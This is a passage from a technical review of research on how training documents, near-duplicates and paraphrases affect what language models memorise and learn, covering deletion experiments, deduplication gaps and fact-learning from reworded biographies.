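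For questions with few relevant documents, the removal made little difference because the original model could rarely answer them. A document may therefore also have a small effect because the model never learned its content. The deleted group only roughly matched the documents that state a fact. In a sample of 300, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

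In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to two open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B. They took versions of the models saved early in pretraining, replaced selected documents in the next stretch of data, and retrained the models on that stretch. They measured the effect on facts that the models had first got right at the end of that stretch in the original training.

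For simple facts, such as the capital of France, the researchers first replaced all documents in the stretch of training data that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris". These were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models then got fewer of the facts right, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer for that type of fact. When the researchers also replaced documents that mentioned only one of the two parts, the models no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

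This suggests that documents mentioning only Paris or only France help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France, even though they do not state it. But the larger replacement affected 17% to 44% of the documents in the stretch. A model trained on almost no text about Paris may fail because it has barely learned the name, so the experiment does not show which of these documents helped or how.

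Exam questions often do not mention two clear names, so the researchers searched for each question together with its correct answer and replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents. They compared BM25 with DPR, which searches by embedding similarity. The table shows accuracy on the selected questions after they repeated the stretch of training, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Question set | Original documents | Without DPR's choices | Without BM25's choices | Most common answer |
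|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | MMLU | 89.8% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 78.0% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | SciQ | 89.8% | 59.4% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 57.1% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

In all six cases, removing the documents that shared words with a question lowered accuracy more than removing those that an embedding model rated as similar. This is evidence that documents with matching words were important for these questions, but a better embedding search might have found more of the reworded ones. Neither removal lowered accuracy to the level reached by always giving the most common answer. The models could have learned part of the content from earlier data, from documents that the searches missed, or by combining several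 documents. The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues had a similar problem because near-duplicates escaped their filter.

The column for the original documents shows how much the results vary by chance. The researchers had selected questions that the models answered correctly at this point in their original training, yet after repeating the same stretch of training with the same documents, the models answered 10% to 22% of them incorrectly. The researchers attribute this to small variations in how the computation runs across several processors. The experiment also ended soon after the documents were replaced, so it does not show whether the finished models would have caught up by learning the same facts later.

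### A single passage seen once

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of one short passage over an entire training run. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, in eight groups of four. The four models in each group started with the same parameters and read the same data in the same order, and their parameters were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536.

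At that step, three of the four models in each group received a new text in one of the batch's 256 rows. The new row contained a 194-token passage, surrounded by text that was the same for all three. One model's passage was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles. Another's was about Jimmie Nicol, who really stood in for Ringo Starr on a tour in 1964. The third model received random characters, and the fourth kept the original row.

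Any change to the training data, however small, sends the rest of the run along a slightly different path, so a model that received a passage can differ from the one that kept the original row for reasons unrelated to the passage's content. The average difference in training loss from the unchanged model was below 0.0001 nats ten steps after the change and about 0.01 nats after some 100 steps. By the end of training, the distance between the parameters of a changed model and its unchanged counterpart was 44% of the distance between models from different groups. Random characters moved the parameters about as far as the two biographies did, so a large change in the parameters does not show that a model has retained a passage's content.

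Because of this drift, the researchers compared the two models trained on biographies with each other. For the passage about Harrington, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on it from the loss of the model trained on text about Nicol, and they did the reverse for the passage about Nicol. Comparing with the unchanged models would have been misleading because, at the end of training, one set of changed models differed from them by 0.052 nats per token on a passage it had not been trained on.

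| Passage | Gain 50 steps later | Difference at the end | Smallest detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 nats | 0.010 nats | 0.025 nats |
| Real drummer | 0.044 nats | −0.009 nats | 0.079 nats |

Fifty steps after training on a passage, the models predicted it better in all eight groups. By the end, neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The last column gives the effect size that the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

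The study would probably have detected the initial gain on the passage about the pianist if it had lasted. Its failure to do so is evidence that at least part of the gain disappeared, although more than half could have remained undetected. The evidence for the drummer is much weaker because the initial gain of 0.044 nats is below the smallest detectable effect of 0.079 nats. The entire gain could have lasted undetected.

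An undetected effect could also matter more than its size per token suggests. A gain of 0.025 nats per token adds up to 4.8 nats over 194 tokens, which would make the whole passage about 125 times more probable. The model would still almost never write it, because at a loss of 3.2 nats per token, roughly what these models reached on ordinary text, a particular passage of this length has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷⁰.

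The passage appeared only once, when training was about 2% complete, and the models then trained on another 2.4 billion tokens, which gave later text ample opportunity to overwrite its effect. A document that appears near the end of training, or many times, could leave a larger trace, and a bigger model might retain more from a single exposure. The researchers tried only one position, one passage length and one pair of biographies, and they decided to measure the passages' loss after they had planned the experiment. They also tested the passages only in their original wording, so the results don't show whether a model that had lost the exact phrasing might still answer a question about Harrington's career slightly better.

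The training data also contained a separate 2,735-token article about Nicol, which mentioned his time with the Beatles and his bankruptcy. All the models were trained on that article, so even those trained without the passage about him could learn some of the passage's facts.

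## How altered copies add to memorisation

When training data contains several slightly different copies of a text, each copy's effect can look small even though the model reproduces the text more closely. Meeus and colleagues found this with answers that differed by one token. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much one altered copy adds to memorisation compared with one exact copy, and found that near-duplicates add a great deal and paraphrases much less. Other experiments test the effect of altered copies when no exact copy is left.

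### Planting passages and testing for them

Shilov and colleagues needed passages that were new to the models, so they used Llama 2 7B to write 200 of them, each 100 tokens long. They randomly selected half for the training data and inserted each selected passage, along with nine altered copies, at random places in a public-domain book. They then continued pretraining an existing model on the resulting 100 books for one pass.

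To measure memorisation, they used *membership inference*, a way of judging from a model's predictions whether its training data contained a given text. For each original passage, they divided the trained model's loss by Llama 2's loss on the same passage. This corrects for passages that are easy for any model to predict, so a low ratio suggests that the trained model had learned the passage from the books. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen one that was not planted. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

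For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the AUC was 0.612 with one exact copy of each passage and 0.964 with ten. With one exact copy and nine copies that each had ten replaced tokens, it was 0.923. The nine altered copies therefore raised the AUC 88% as much as nine more exact copies did. This percentage does not measure how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation relative to an exact one, because the AUC flattens as it approaches 1 and the last few exact copies raise it very little.

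The researchers therefore converted the AUC into a number of exact copies. They trained more models with one, two, three and up to ten exact copies of each passage, and looked up which number gave the same AUC as the altered copies. In one run with ten replaced tokens, the AUC was 36% of the way from the value for six exact copies to the value for seven, which makes 6.36 copies. One of these is the original, which was always in the data. The other 5.36 are the contribution of the nine altered copies, so each was worth

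ρ = (6.36 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 5.36 / 9 ≈ 0.60.

This number, ρ, is the *exact-duplicate equivalent*. An altered copy with a ρ of 1 adds as much as an exact copy, and one with a ρ of 0 adds nothing. Unlike the AUC, ρ depends little on the model's size or learning rate. The smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, reached an AUC of only 0.61 with ten exact copies, but its ρ values were only slightly higher than those of the larger versions.

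### Replaced, inserted and shuffled tokens

The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens replaced (of 100) | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Two copies with ten replaced tokens each add more to memorisation than one exact copy does. With half of the tokens replaced, it takes about five copies to match an exact one. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results. Across the four models, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with ten replaced tokens and between 0.13 and 0.19 with 50.

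The experiments show that altered copies strengthen a model's memory of an exact copy, but not that a model could reconstruct the passage from altered copies alone. In the main experiment, every copy had different tokens replaced, so the model could have assembled the passage from pieces of different copies, as the word "mosaic" suggests. But ρ was much the same when the researchers replaced tokens at the same positions in all nine copies, where the model could learn the missing tokens only from the exact copy.

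The researchers also cut passages into pieces of 20 tokens and inserted random tokens between them. ρ was 0.83 with one random token in each gap and 0.70 with ten. Some of this effect came from the pieces themselves, since ρ was 0.48 when they were scattered separately through the data. The rest suggests that the model learned to connect the pieces despite the noise. Even when a random token separated every token from the next, ρ was 0.21.

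Changing the order lowered ρ more. When the researchers shuffled pieces of a passage so that 10% of all token pairs were in the wrong order, ρ fell to about 0.53. With ten-token pieces and half of all pairs in the wrong order, it was still 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same pieces were scattered separately.

A model can retain a detectable trace of a passage without reproducing it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases in which membership inference scored 0.97 even though the models reproduced none of the training passages. Shilov and colleagues therefore also gave their models the first 50 tokens of each planted passage and used BLEU to compare the continuation with the original. The table shows the average BLEU scores.

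| Copies in the training data | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact | 0.175 | 0.308 |
| One exact, nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| One exact, nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| One exact | 0.062 | 0.059 |

Copies with ten replaced tokens clearly brought the text the models generated closer to the original. Copies with 50 replaced tokens did not change the smaller model's average score and hardly changed the larger one's, although membership inference had detected their effect. All these scores are low. Even with ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced only 5 of the 100 continuations in full.

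### Shared words or shared meaning

To test whether meaning mattered, the researchers first varied the replacement tokens, choosing them either at random or from the ten most likely predictions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. With ten tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 for the likely words and 0.54 for the random ones. With fifteen tokens replaced by likely words, ρ fell to 0.52, so choosing suitable words mattered less than keeping five more of the original tokens.

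However, a likely word can still change the meaning. In "The morning ferry leaves Port Ellery at 9:15", a model might replace "9:15" with "noon", which fits the sentence but changes the departure time. The comparison is therefore mainly between fluent and garbled text.

The researchers also tested real paraphrases. They asked three language models to rephrase each passage in nine ways, then planted these versions together with the original. The table shows the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B alongside those for copies with random replacements. The last three columns give the average number of single tokens, pairs and runs of four tokens that an altered version shared with the original.

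| Altered versions | ρ | Single tokens | Pairs | Runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 37 | 17 | 8 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 56 | 31 | 16 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 73 | 48 | 29 |
| 15 random replacements | 0.43 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| 20 random replacements | 0.34 | 90 | 70 | 42 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 88 | 63 | 33 |

A passage with 15 random words in it makes little sense, yet it added more to memorisation than any of the paraphrases did. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original also had a higher ρ. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mostly on shared tokens, but they do not rule out that meaning has some effect.

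The trend among the paraphrases is weak evidence by itself, because it is based on only three models and a paraphrase that departs further from the wording may also lose more of the meaning. One comparison in the table also suggests that shared wording is not the only factor. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a higher ρ than the copies with 25 random replacements, even though they shared fewer tokens, pairs and runs with the originals. The paraphrases' meaning or fluency could explain the difference. The overlap also varied widely between paraphrases, so a few close copies may have raised the average.

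A more basic limit is that the test measures how well a model predicts one exact string. A model trained on paraphrases of the ferry sentence might learn when the boat leaves without becoming much more likely to write "The morning ferry leaves Port Ellery". Most of the loss on that sentence comes from the choice of words, which the paraphrases do not teach. So ρ can be low even when the model has learned the content, and other experiments show that models do learn facts from paraphrases.

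News coverage can blur this distinction. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Imperial College London's announcement of the study, Ntumba (2026) writes that "reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is roughly true of text with a few replaced tokens, but the study's paraphrases contributed only 13% to 34% as much as exact copies.

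The models were also small, with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers only continued their pretraining on 8.8 million tokens. A passage and its nine altered copies made up about 1% of an average book, a far higher concentration than most texts have in pretraining data. The researchers note that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores for translations increase with model size, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

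The full pretraining run of the open model Apertus provides some evidence about near-duplicates. Its developers used *Goldfish loss*, which reduces memorisation by leaving some tokens out of the training loss. The 50 tokens before a given token determine whether it is left out, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage recurs. But *Apertus* (2025) explains that a small edit among those 50 tokens changes which tokens are left out. A slightly different copy can therefore teach the model the tokens that were left out of the first.

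### What deduplication misses

Developers try to remove repeated text before training, a step called *deduplication*. According to a 2022 result cited in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the original data generated about ten times as much memorised text as models trained after exact and near-duplicates were removed. Repetition can also waste computing power. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues used repeated documents for 10% of the training of a model with 344 million parameters. At the most harmful number of repeats, the model performed only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. They tested exact repeats, but point out that deduplicated collections still contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates.

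The most common method compares whole documents. It divides each document into overlapping runs of tokens and calculates what share of all the distinct runs in the two documents occurs in both. MinHash estimates this share from short summaries of the documents, which avoids comparing every pair in full.

To build SlimPajama, a public training dataset of 627 billion tokens, its developers compared documents by their runs of 13 tokens and removed those with a similarity above 0.8. This eliminated almost half of the original data, but such a filter can miss very similar documents. If two documents of 1,000 tokens differ only in every twentieth token, each has 988 runs of 13 tokens. Of the 1,626 distinct runs in the two documents, 350 occur in both, so the similarity is only 0.22, although 95% of the tokens match. If two documents of this length share only a 200-token passage, their similarity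 is 0.11, and the passage remains in both.

To see how many near-duplicates remained in SlimPajama, Shilov and colleagues selected 100 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times word for word. They searched 5% of the dataset for similar passages and extrapolated to the rest. They measured similarity by edit distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other. On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from software licences, and others from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow a template and differ in little more than the name and a few details.

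The selection favoured frequently copied text, and the researchers expect a random passage to have far fewer near-duplicates. However, more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times, so the selected ones are not isolated cases.

The researchers also repeated their planting experiment with near-duplicates from SlimPajama. The ρ was 0.71 for copies within ten edits, 0.67 for copies with 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for copies with 41 to 50. These values exceed those for artificial copies with a similar number of replaced tokens, perhaps because edits in real text are more concentrated and leave longer runs of text intact.

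Some developers also remove individual passages if at least 50 consecutive tokens are repeated. A copy of a 100-token passage that differs only at positions 34 and 67 would escape this rule, because no unchanged run is longer than 33 tokens. According to the first table, such a copy would still have a ρ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Shilov and colleagues estimate that the rule would leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each selected passage. Lowering the limit to 20 consecutive tokens would catch more, but it would also delete more useful text.

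Newer methods solve only part of the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing exact copies, using MinHash to find candidates, and then checking most of them by edit distance. The last step only discards false matches, so it cannot find near-duplicates that MinHash missed. Methods that search for repeated passages within documents often divide the data into parts to make the search manageable. The result then depends on which copies end up in the same part, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out.

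### Completing passages after deleting every exact copy

Shilov and colleagues always left one exact copy in the data, so their results do not show what altered copies can do alone. The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, and it could at first complete 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these sequences from the data, using filters of different strengths, and retrained the model. The table shows how many of the sequences a retrained model still completed at each filter strength.

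| Filter deletes passages that share | Training tokens left | Deleted sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 consecutive tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 consecutive tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 consecutive tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The sequences that a new model completed after the weakest filter included one from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The training data still contained versions of it with different capitalisation or punctuation, and one that replaced "speedy and public" with an ellipsis. Many other sequences were website templates, such as the standard text on pages about the origin of surnames. The researchers searched for near-duplicates of only six sequences, because each search meant comparing a sequence with the whole dataset.

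Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with an OLMo 2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens of training data. They chose 1,000 sequences that an earlier model could complete and replaced all training sequences that contained them word for word. The new model still completed 74.4% of them according to the main text (the appendix gives the figure only as above 60%). This rate may be higher than the 40% in the original study because many of the sequences were software licences and other standard text, and a larger dataset probably contains more versions of these.

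Bordt and Pawelczyk ran nine other experiments in the same training run to save computation. They checked that none of these had put the deleted sequences back into the data, but their general test for interference between experiments was not suitable for this one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a text from altered copies alone. They chose three texts of about 250 tokens, including a social media post, all recent enough that the models had almost certainly not been trained on them. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each text. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original post word for word from versions with about half of their tokens replaced by random ones. The large number of versions makes up for how little each one adds. If contributions simply added up, 1,000 copies with a ρ between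 0.13 and 0.19 would be worth 130 to 190 exact copies.

This is much stronger evidence that a model can assemble a text from fragments, but nobody would produce such versions by accident. The experiment also used no paraphrases, since every version kept about half of the original tokens in place. Among the passages that a model could still generate after they were deleted from ordinary web data, Liu and colleagues found none that the model had put together creatively rather than from similar text or a recognisable pattern.

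### When a passage counts as training data

Many studies decide whether a passage was in the training data by checking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Liu and colleagues count a passage as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with the data. They found that no choice of n works well. With n = 50, the Sixth Amendment passage counted as absent from the training data, although a reader would say it was there. With n = 5, a common phrase is enough to make a passage a member, and filtering with this setting deleted 31% of the data.

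Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues counted passages as absent even when the data contained near-duplicates of them. Their own definition counts a copy with a missing comma as present, but it requires choosing how many edits to tolerate. In their experiment on near-exact copying, they allowed five edits in 50 tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues searched for similar passages with up to 19. Some of the passages that explain the surviving completions may therefore fall outside the stricter limit. The altered social media posts, with about half of their tokens replaced, certainly would. A limit high enough to include them would also accept many pairs of texts that share a template but state different facts.

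The choice also matters when someone asks a developer to remove a text from a model. Researchers usually judge removal methods by comparing the result with a model retrained without the text. Liu and colleagues retrained models in this way, and the new models still generated many of the deleted passages. To stop a model from reproducing a text, a developer may therefore also have to remove the altered copies from the training data, or block the text when the model generates it.

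## Learning facts from reworded biographies

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases do much less than exact copies to help a model memorize exact wording, but they may still teach it the content. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HUBBLE* by pretraining models of up to 8 billion parameters on many versions of a text and then asking for the facts in it. Given only a person's name, their larger model recalled personal facts better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. However, training on paraphrased exam questions did not help it answer the originals.

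### Inserting biographies at random

Hubble is a set of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters that follow the design of Meta's Llama 3. Wei and colleagues trained them from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For some of the models, they inserted extra texts between the ordinary documents, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They chose at random how many times each text would appear, from 0 to 256, so the frequently inserted texts do not differ systematically from those left out. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the extra texts. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 training steps, and all the insertions together make up 0.08% of the data.

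Each biography follows a template of successive sentences that give the person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a 32-character identifier.

For two further models, one of each size, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the biographies and the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If a biography was due to appear 256 times, the model trained on 256 different paraphrases of it instead. The researchers kept a paraphrased biography only if a program could find every fact in it, so the names, places and dates recur in all versions and only the text around them changes. The results are compatible with the finding that memorisation depends mostly on shared tokens, because the shared tokens include the answers to the test questions.

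### Recovering a fact from a name

Wei and colleagues tested what the models had learned by removing one fact from a biography and varying how much of the rest they showed them. The prompts for the university of a person called Dora Sloan look like this.

| Prompt | What the model reads besides the sentence about the university |
|---|---|
| Full biography | All the other sentences, before and after |
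| Preceding text | Her nationality and birthplace |
| Introduction | Her nationality |
| Name only | Nothing; the sentence begins with her full name |

In one version of the test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to 10 possible answers (15 for email addresses). In another, the model had to write the answer itself, which it could do only if the prompt stopped before the missing fact.

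When given the full biography and a choice of answers, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time. The prompts used the wording of the original template, which favoured the model trained on exact copies. The model trained on paraphrases had not seen that wording in training, so its 89% accuracy shows that it had learned most of the facts despite the rewording. Some of this accuracy needs no training on the biographies, since even the standard models could often guess a nationality from a name.

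When the prompt contained only the name, the order reversed for biographies with many repetitions, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recovered more facts than the one trained on exact copies. The researchers conclude that paraphrases had given it a stronger "semantic memory". But the result depended on the size of the model and the type of test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the facts at all. The researchers also did only one training run for each combination of model size and type of text, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

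The models trained on exact copies seem to have learned much of each biography as a sequence, where each sentence helped them predict the next. This may be why a bare name was a poor prompt. When given only the name and nationality, they did worse on most facts that came later in the biography. Email addresses were an exception, probably because they contain the person's first name. The models could write out the identifier when given the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic statement.

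### Why varied wording makes facts retrievable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) examined this problem in detail in *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier study with much smaller models. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. The questions were direct, such as which company a person worked for, and only an exact answer counted as correct.

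| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

After training on one biography per person, the model could predict the facts almost perfectly when given the biography from the beginning, but it could not answer most questions about them. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the same biographies 1,350 times, failed in the same way. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording, and doing both helped far more than either alone. Adding French translations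 also raised accuracy to about 40%.

To see where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

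When the text of a biography never changes, many different rules predict a fact in it equally well. Suppose a biography always states that Anya was born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT and works at Meta. A model can predict "Meta" from the birth date and university together, without connecting it to Anya. This works whenever the biography appears in full, but it fails when a question gives only her name. In shuffled and reworded biographies, the employer sometimes comes before the other facts, so the name is the only clue that is always available. Grosse and colleagues found a similar dependence on order when a sentence named the president of Astrobia before describing the office.

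The model was also better at answering questions about invented people with only one biography each when other invented people had several varied ones. A reworded document can therefore contribute to an answer about someone it never mentions, by changing how the model stores facts in general. Including questions in the pretraining data had a similar effect. When the model trained on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

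### Faster learning, faster forgetting

In an experiment with a larger model a year later, paraphrases helped much less. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models trained on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same wording or as a different paraphrase each time.

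After every step, the researchers measured the probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came directly from the passage, some were reworded versions of those sentences, and others combined several facts. Exact copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did for all three types. But the models lost the gain from exact copies faster, and after 2,000 steps, exact copies and paraphrases had led to about the same improvement. Paraphrases did almost remove the difference between the original test sentences and the reworded ones.

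As the model forgot, it lost about the same share of its original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. The *decay constant* measures this loss. Each cell of the table gives the constant after exact copies on the left and after paraphrases on the right. The columns show how much pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model had already received.

| Test sentence | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
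|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Combines facts | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

In the middle column, for example, the model lost its gain on the original sentences about a fifth faster after training on exact copies than after training on paraphrases (0.25 compared with 0.21). Chang and colleagues see the slower forgetting after paraphrases as a reason to remove duplicates from training data. The last column, which covers late pretraining, supports this less well. The constants for reworded sentences were equal, and the model forgot combinations of facts faster after training on paraphrases.

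According to the same study, a model can build up knowledge of a fact only if the fact recurs before the gain from the previous exposure is lost. Results from the Hubble models are consistent with this. When Wei and colleagues inserted exact copies only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model did not retain them. Copies inserted in the last quarter had more effect than the same number spread over the whole run. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with paraphrases, so it is unclear whether facts learned from varied text would have lasted longer.

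### Why the results differ

One explanation for the conflicting results is batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, note that the experiment with the 100,000 biographies used batches of 96 sequences, while the OLMo experiment used 2,048. To test the effect, they continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on new documents with different batch sizes and included these documents in every batch.

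With 64 sequences per batch, training on the original text improved a 7-billion-parameter model for about 20 exposures, and then its performance collapsed. When the original was rotated with nine paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents this kind of overfitting. With 256 sequences per batch, training on the original text alone worked about as well as using the paraphrases for questions that required combining facts, and better for simple facts. A 1-billion-parameter model did not benefit from paraphrases, even in small batches.

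This experiment used only six documents, and the two older studies differed in many other ways. For example, the small GPT-2 model had trained only on the invented biographies. Batch size also does not explain the Hubble result, where paraphrases helped in one test even though each batch contained 1,024 sequences.

The type of test probably matters too. The small GPT-2 model and the Hubble models had to produce a fact from a name, without the sentences that normally came before the fact. The OLMo models completed sentences that followed the original passage closely, even when paraphrased. A model that has learned a passage as a fixed sequence can complete such sentences well and still fail when given only a name.

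### More than a paraphrase

Lee and colleagues also tried more extensive rewriting. They chose 36 documents that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. GPT-5-mini rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps with 1,024 sequences per batch. Each condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. The last column gives the average log-probability of the exact phrase that completes a factual statement. A number closer to zero means the phrase is more probable.

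| Training text | Factual questions | Questions combining facts | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

The model trained on rewrites but not on the original documents answered the most multiple-choice questions about those documents correctly. However, it assigned the exact phrases a typical probability about seven times lower than the model trained on the originals alone did. Studies that measure only correct answers or only phrase probabilities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the rewrites or the originals contributed more to what a model learned.

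The rewrites might have added knowledge from GPT-5-mini instead of explaining what was already in the documents. To test this, the researchers generated rewrites with eleven setups, using models of various sizes. All eleven led to better results on factual questions than paraphrases did, and stronger models did not write more useful rewrites. The answer phrases also appeared less often in the rewrites than in the originals or paraphrases, so repetition of the answers cannot explain the gain. However, adding rewrites brought little benefit for a model with 1 billion parameters.

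Fine-tuning shows a similar difference between reciting a fact and using it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They taught a fact either by repeating it in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. One test question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After repetition, the models often stated the right fact without answering the question. Counting such responses as correct raised accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points after repetition, but by 3 to 4 points after varied examples.

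The varied examples also included applications of the facts, so the researchers tried 24 prompts that only asked for the fact in different ways. With these prompts, the difference fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Extra training on the repeated statements did not consistently improve the models' ability to apply the facts, so the variety itself seems to have helped.

The form of later training texts also mattered. After learning twenty facts one after another, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if every fact came as a repeated statement, and 46% if every fact came in varied examples. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. It still correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if the ten later facts came in varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements.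 The form of the original fact made no clear difference. A document can still have a measurable effect without contributing to any correct answer. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of its initial gain in log-probability.

### What paraphrases fail to teach

Varied text taught larger models to get from a name to a fact without the original sentences in between, which exact copies often failed to do. Varied text is less useful than exact copies for teaching a particular wording. To measure how quickly exact copies teach wording, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training data. With as few as four copies, the models gave the inserted sentence a higher probability than its partner more often than chance would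 explain. The test measures only which sentence is more probable, so it does not show whether the partner also became more probable.

A model trained on exact copies can also fail to recognise the same content in another form. The Hubble training data included chat logs between a chatbot and users with invented personalities. One user calls dancing a "ticket to fame" and complains about country music. The models did not train on the matching description, which says that this person is a great dancer and hates country music. The models memorised the chats, but when they had to pick the right description for a username from ten options, they did little better than guessing. When they had to match a description to a username, the best result was 34%.

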